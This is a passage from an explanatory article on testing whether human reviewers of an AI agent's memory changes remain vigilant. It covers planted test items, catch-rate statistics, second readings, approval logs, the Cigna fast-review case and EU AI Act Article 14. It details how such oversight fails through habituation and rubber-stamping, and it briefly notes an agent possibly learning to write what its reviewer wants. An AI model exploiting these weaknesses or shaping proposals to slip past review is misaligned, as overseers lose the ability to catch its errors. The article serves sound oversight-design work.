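Seeding makes bad items more common, which should partly undo the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched screens of letters for a T or an O. In one experiment, they added 50 screens with planted targets to 150 ordinary screens, which doubled the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%. The students' catch rate on the ordinary screens rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false reports.

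The gain was not reliably different when nobody told the students which screens had contained a planted target. Becker and colleagues conclude that it came mainly from students believing that targets were more common. In another experiment, some students' planted targets were all the same letter, and those students got no better at finding the other letter. An owner who plants only forged addresses may therefore make her reviewers better at catching forged addresses but no better at catching the archive rule.

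Other research suggests that the gain can come with more false alarms, which in a memory queue are useful changes that reviewers reject and the agent never learns. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms.

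Planting bad changes in the queue can make the reviewer more alert, which improves protection but may also inflate the catch rate. The rate could fall once the owner stops planting them. This distortion is largest in small queues. If the shop owner gets ten proposals a week and one in a hundred is bad, a single planted change each week raises the share of bad proposals she sees from 1% to 10%. The owner of such a queue should treat the measured rate as an upper estimate and keep planting some bad changes for as long as she relies on that rate.

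Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target. But in Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift towards reluctance to report targets, probably because nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find. The gate should therefore give feedback only on planted entries.

### What 14 catches out of 20 can prove

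Suppose the company's reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeds in a month. Her measured catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%, so she may be missing more than half of the bad changes or only one in eight. If she catches 10 of 20 the next month, the drop could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in her catch rate from 80% to 60%, the company would need about 80 seeds before the fall and 80 after it. At one seed per working day, each set of 80 would take about four months.

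Twenty seeds are enough for a cruder rule if the company sets it in advance, such as investigating whenever a reviewer catches 12 or fewer. Under that rule, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% would trigger an investigation about 3% of the time, and one whose true rate is 50% would avoid one about 13% of the time. The company could also pool results from several reviewers, from which it would learn more about the queue and the screen than about any one reviewer.

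### Reading decisions a second time

Seeds have known answers but are artificial, so it is also worth having a second reviewer recheck a sample of real changes, even though their correct answers aren't known. This reviewer should have more time than the first and access to the sources. She should see approved, rejected and automatically passed changes mixed together, without being shown the earlier decisions.

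In a month of 20 working days, the company's filter sends its reviewer about 864 changes. Say she approves 800 and rejects 64. A second reader checks all 64 rejections and judges 56 bad, so the reviewer blocked eight useful changes. The second reader also checks a random 200 of the approvals and finds four bad ones, or 2%, so about 16 of all 800 are probably bad. By that estimate, the reviewer caught 56 of about 72 bad changes, or 78%.

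This estimate is also rough. Finding four bad changes in 200 is compatible with a true share of about 0.5% to 5%, which puts the catch rate between 58% and 93%. The estimate will be too high if the second reader also misses bad changes, especially if the same wording misleads both readers. When the two disagree, a third person should decide, since the second reader can be wrong too.

If the second reader finds nothing bad in a sample of *n* items, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/*n* of the whole pile is bad. The chance of drawing *n* clean items when a share *p* of all items is bad is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, and the limit comes from setting this to 5% and solving for *p*. For a clean sample of 200, the limit is about 1.5%, or 12 bad items among 800 approvals.

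The same clean sample is far less reassuring for the changes that the filter passed without review, because there are more than 7,000 of them a month. An upper limit of 1.5% allows for about 107 bad changes a month, though this example has only eight. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a clean sample of 3,000 items. Random sampling can rule out a high rate of bad changes, but checking the changes where the filter's checks disagreed is a better way to find the few bad ones.

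Waiting a few weeks before the second reading can help, because some mistakes become visible only later. Someone who rereads the archive rule a month after its approval can see that an unpaid invoice has gone into the archive. But hindsight makes a mistake look more obvious than it was when the shop owner approved the rule.

The shop owner has no second reader and too few proposals for useful statistics. She can still spend ten minutes a month comparing her recent approvals with what each rule has done since. The maker of her agent could run seeded tests with thousands of consenting users. These would show whether the approval screen works for people in general, but not whether it works for her.

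### What the log can and can't show

A log costs almost nothing to keep. Its measures are mostly useful for deciding where to look more closely.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per decision | Some approvals came too fast for anyone to have read the text | That a slow reviewer was reading |
| Runs of approvals | A reviewer has departed from her usual pattern | Carelessness, where bad changes are rare |
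| Edits before approval | She read at least the part she changed | That she noticed the serious mistake |
| Seeds caught, by position in the sitting | Review gets worse as the sitting goes on | Whether tiredness or habituation is the cause |

In the best-known case of suspiciously fast review, ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match its list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 took about ten seconds.

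Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software matched billing codes to speed up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that the review happened after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care.

An average of 1.2 seconds is good evidence that the doctors weren't reading patients' files. It doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, since a simple comparison of codes may often give the right answer. But if comparing codes is enough to decide a case, the doctor's signature adds only the impression that a doctor has considered it. An owner who finds the same pattern in her memory gate has reason to ask whether those entries need human review.

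She can set a floor for her own queue by comparing the time spent on each entry with its length. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 40-word rule takes ten seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it in two seconds hasn't read all of it. The reviewer may not have needed to, if it was the third version of a rule they had edited themselves. Enforcing a minimum time would be a mistake, because people would leave the entry open while looking at something else, and the log would no longer show which approvals were rushed.

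The likelihood of a long run of approvals depends heavily on the share of changes that are bad. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad changes in a queue where 1% are bad has about a 67% chance of approving the next 50 items in a row. In the company's filtered queue, where about 8% are bad, the chance is only 3%, so a run of 50 is worth investigating. Yu and colleagues found that code reviewers approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience, and suggest sending long runs to a second person and rotating reviewers. Rotation would also show whether a newcomer rejects more of the same kind of entry.

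Edits are harder to make by reflex. If the shop owner changes "supplier's mail" to "supplier's receipts", she has understood the rule. If she only corrects its spelling, she has read the words but may not have thought about invoices. If she makes fewer edits over time, she may have stopped reading, or the agent may have learned to write what she wants.

The catch rate by an item's position in the review session is the most informative measure because it uses items with known answers, but it also takes the most work.

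If a reviewer spends less time per word, stops making edits and starts missing seeded bad changes, she has probably stopped reading. Any one of these signs alone is weaker evidence. The second reader can also check the fastest approvals first, as long as the results are kept out of the random sample, where they would make the estimated miss rate too high.

### Deciding what to do about a bad result

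The owner should decide in advance which results will lead to which changes, because otherwise she can explain away every poor month. The numbers below are judgements, and an office that handles payments might want stricter ones.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The catch rate is good early in a sitting or on quiet days, but at least 20 percentage points lower late in a sitting or on busy days | Shrink the queue |
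| Reviewers miss one kind of mistake at any time of day, or reject seeds without being able to say what is wrong with them | Change what the item shows |
| Reviewers still catch 12 or fewer of 20 seeds after both changes, and a model filter catches clearly more of the same kind | Replace the gate with the filter for that kind of change |
| A second reader finds nothing bad in 600 changes of a low-risk kind, and undo works completely | Remove the gate for that kind of change |

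The order matters because the first two remedies keep a person in charge. A reviewer who catches nine seeds in ten during her first 15 minutes doesn't need a better screen. If a reviewer misses broad rules even when she is fresh, a trial run on old messages might help, but a shorter queue won't. After any change, the owner should run a new set of seeds, since the old results measured the previous review process. The proposed clinical measure of alert fatigue would also look for a lasting fall from an established baseline.

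A filter can replace human review for changes it has been shown to judge better than reviewers do, but not for changes to payments, recipients or the approval gate's own settings. If neither the filter nor the reviewer catches enough bad changes of a kind that nobody could undo, the agent shouldn't save that kind of entry.

The standard for removing the review gate is deliberately demanding. Six hundred clean items put the upper limit on the share of bad entries at about 0.5%, and a working undo limits the damage from any that remain. Six hundred consecutive approvals by the reviewer would not meet this standard. After the gate is removed, someone should keep reading a small sample, since a new model or a new source of mail can change the rate of bad entries.

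### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that learns rules for sorting job applicants would probably be in this class, but one that tidies a shop's inbox normally would not. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with safeguards that match the risk.

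Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

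Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded tests. Records of such tests and of second readings would still be stronger evidence of effective oversight than an approval log, though they wouldn't guarantee compliance.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk rules. The rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
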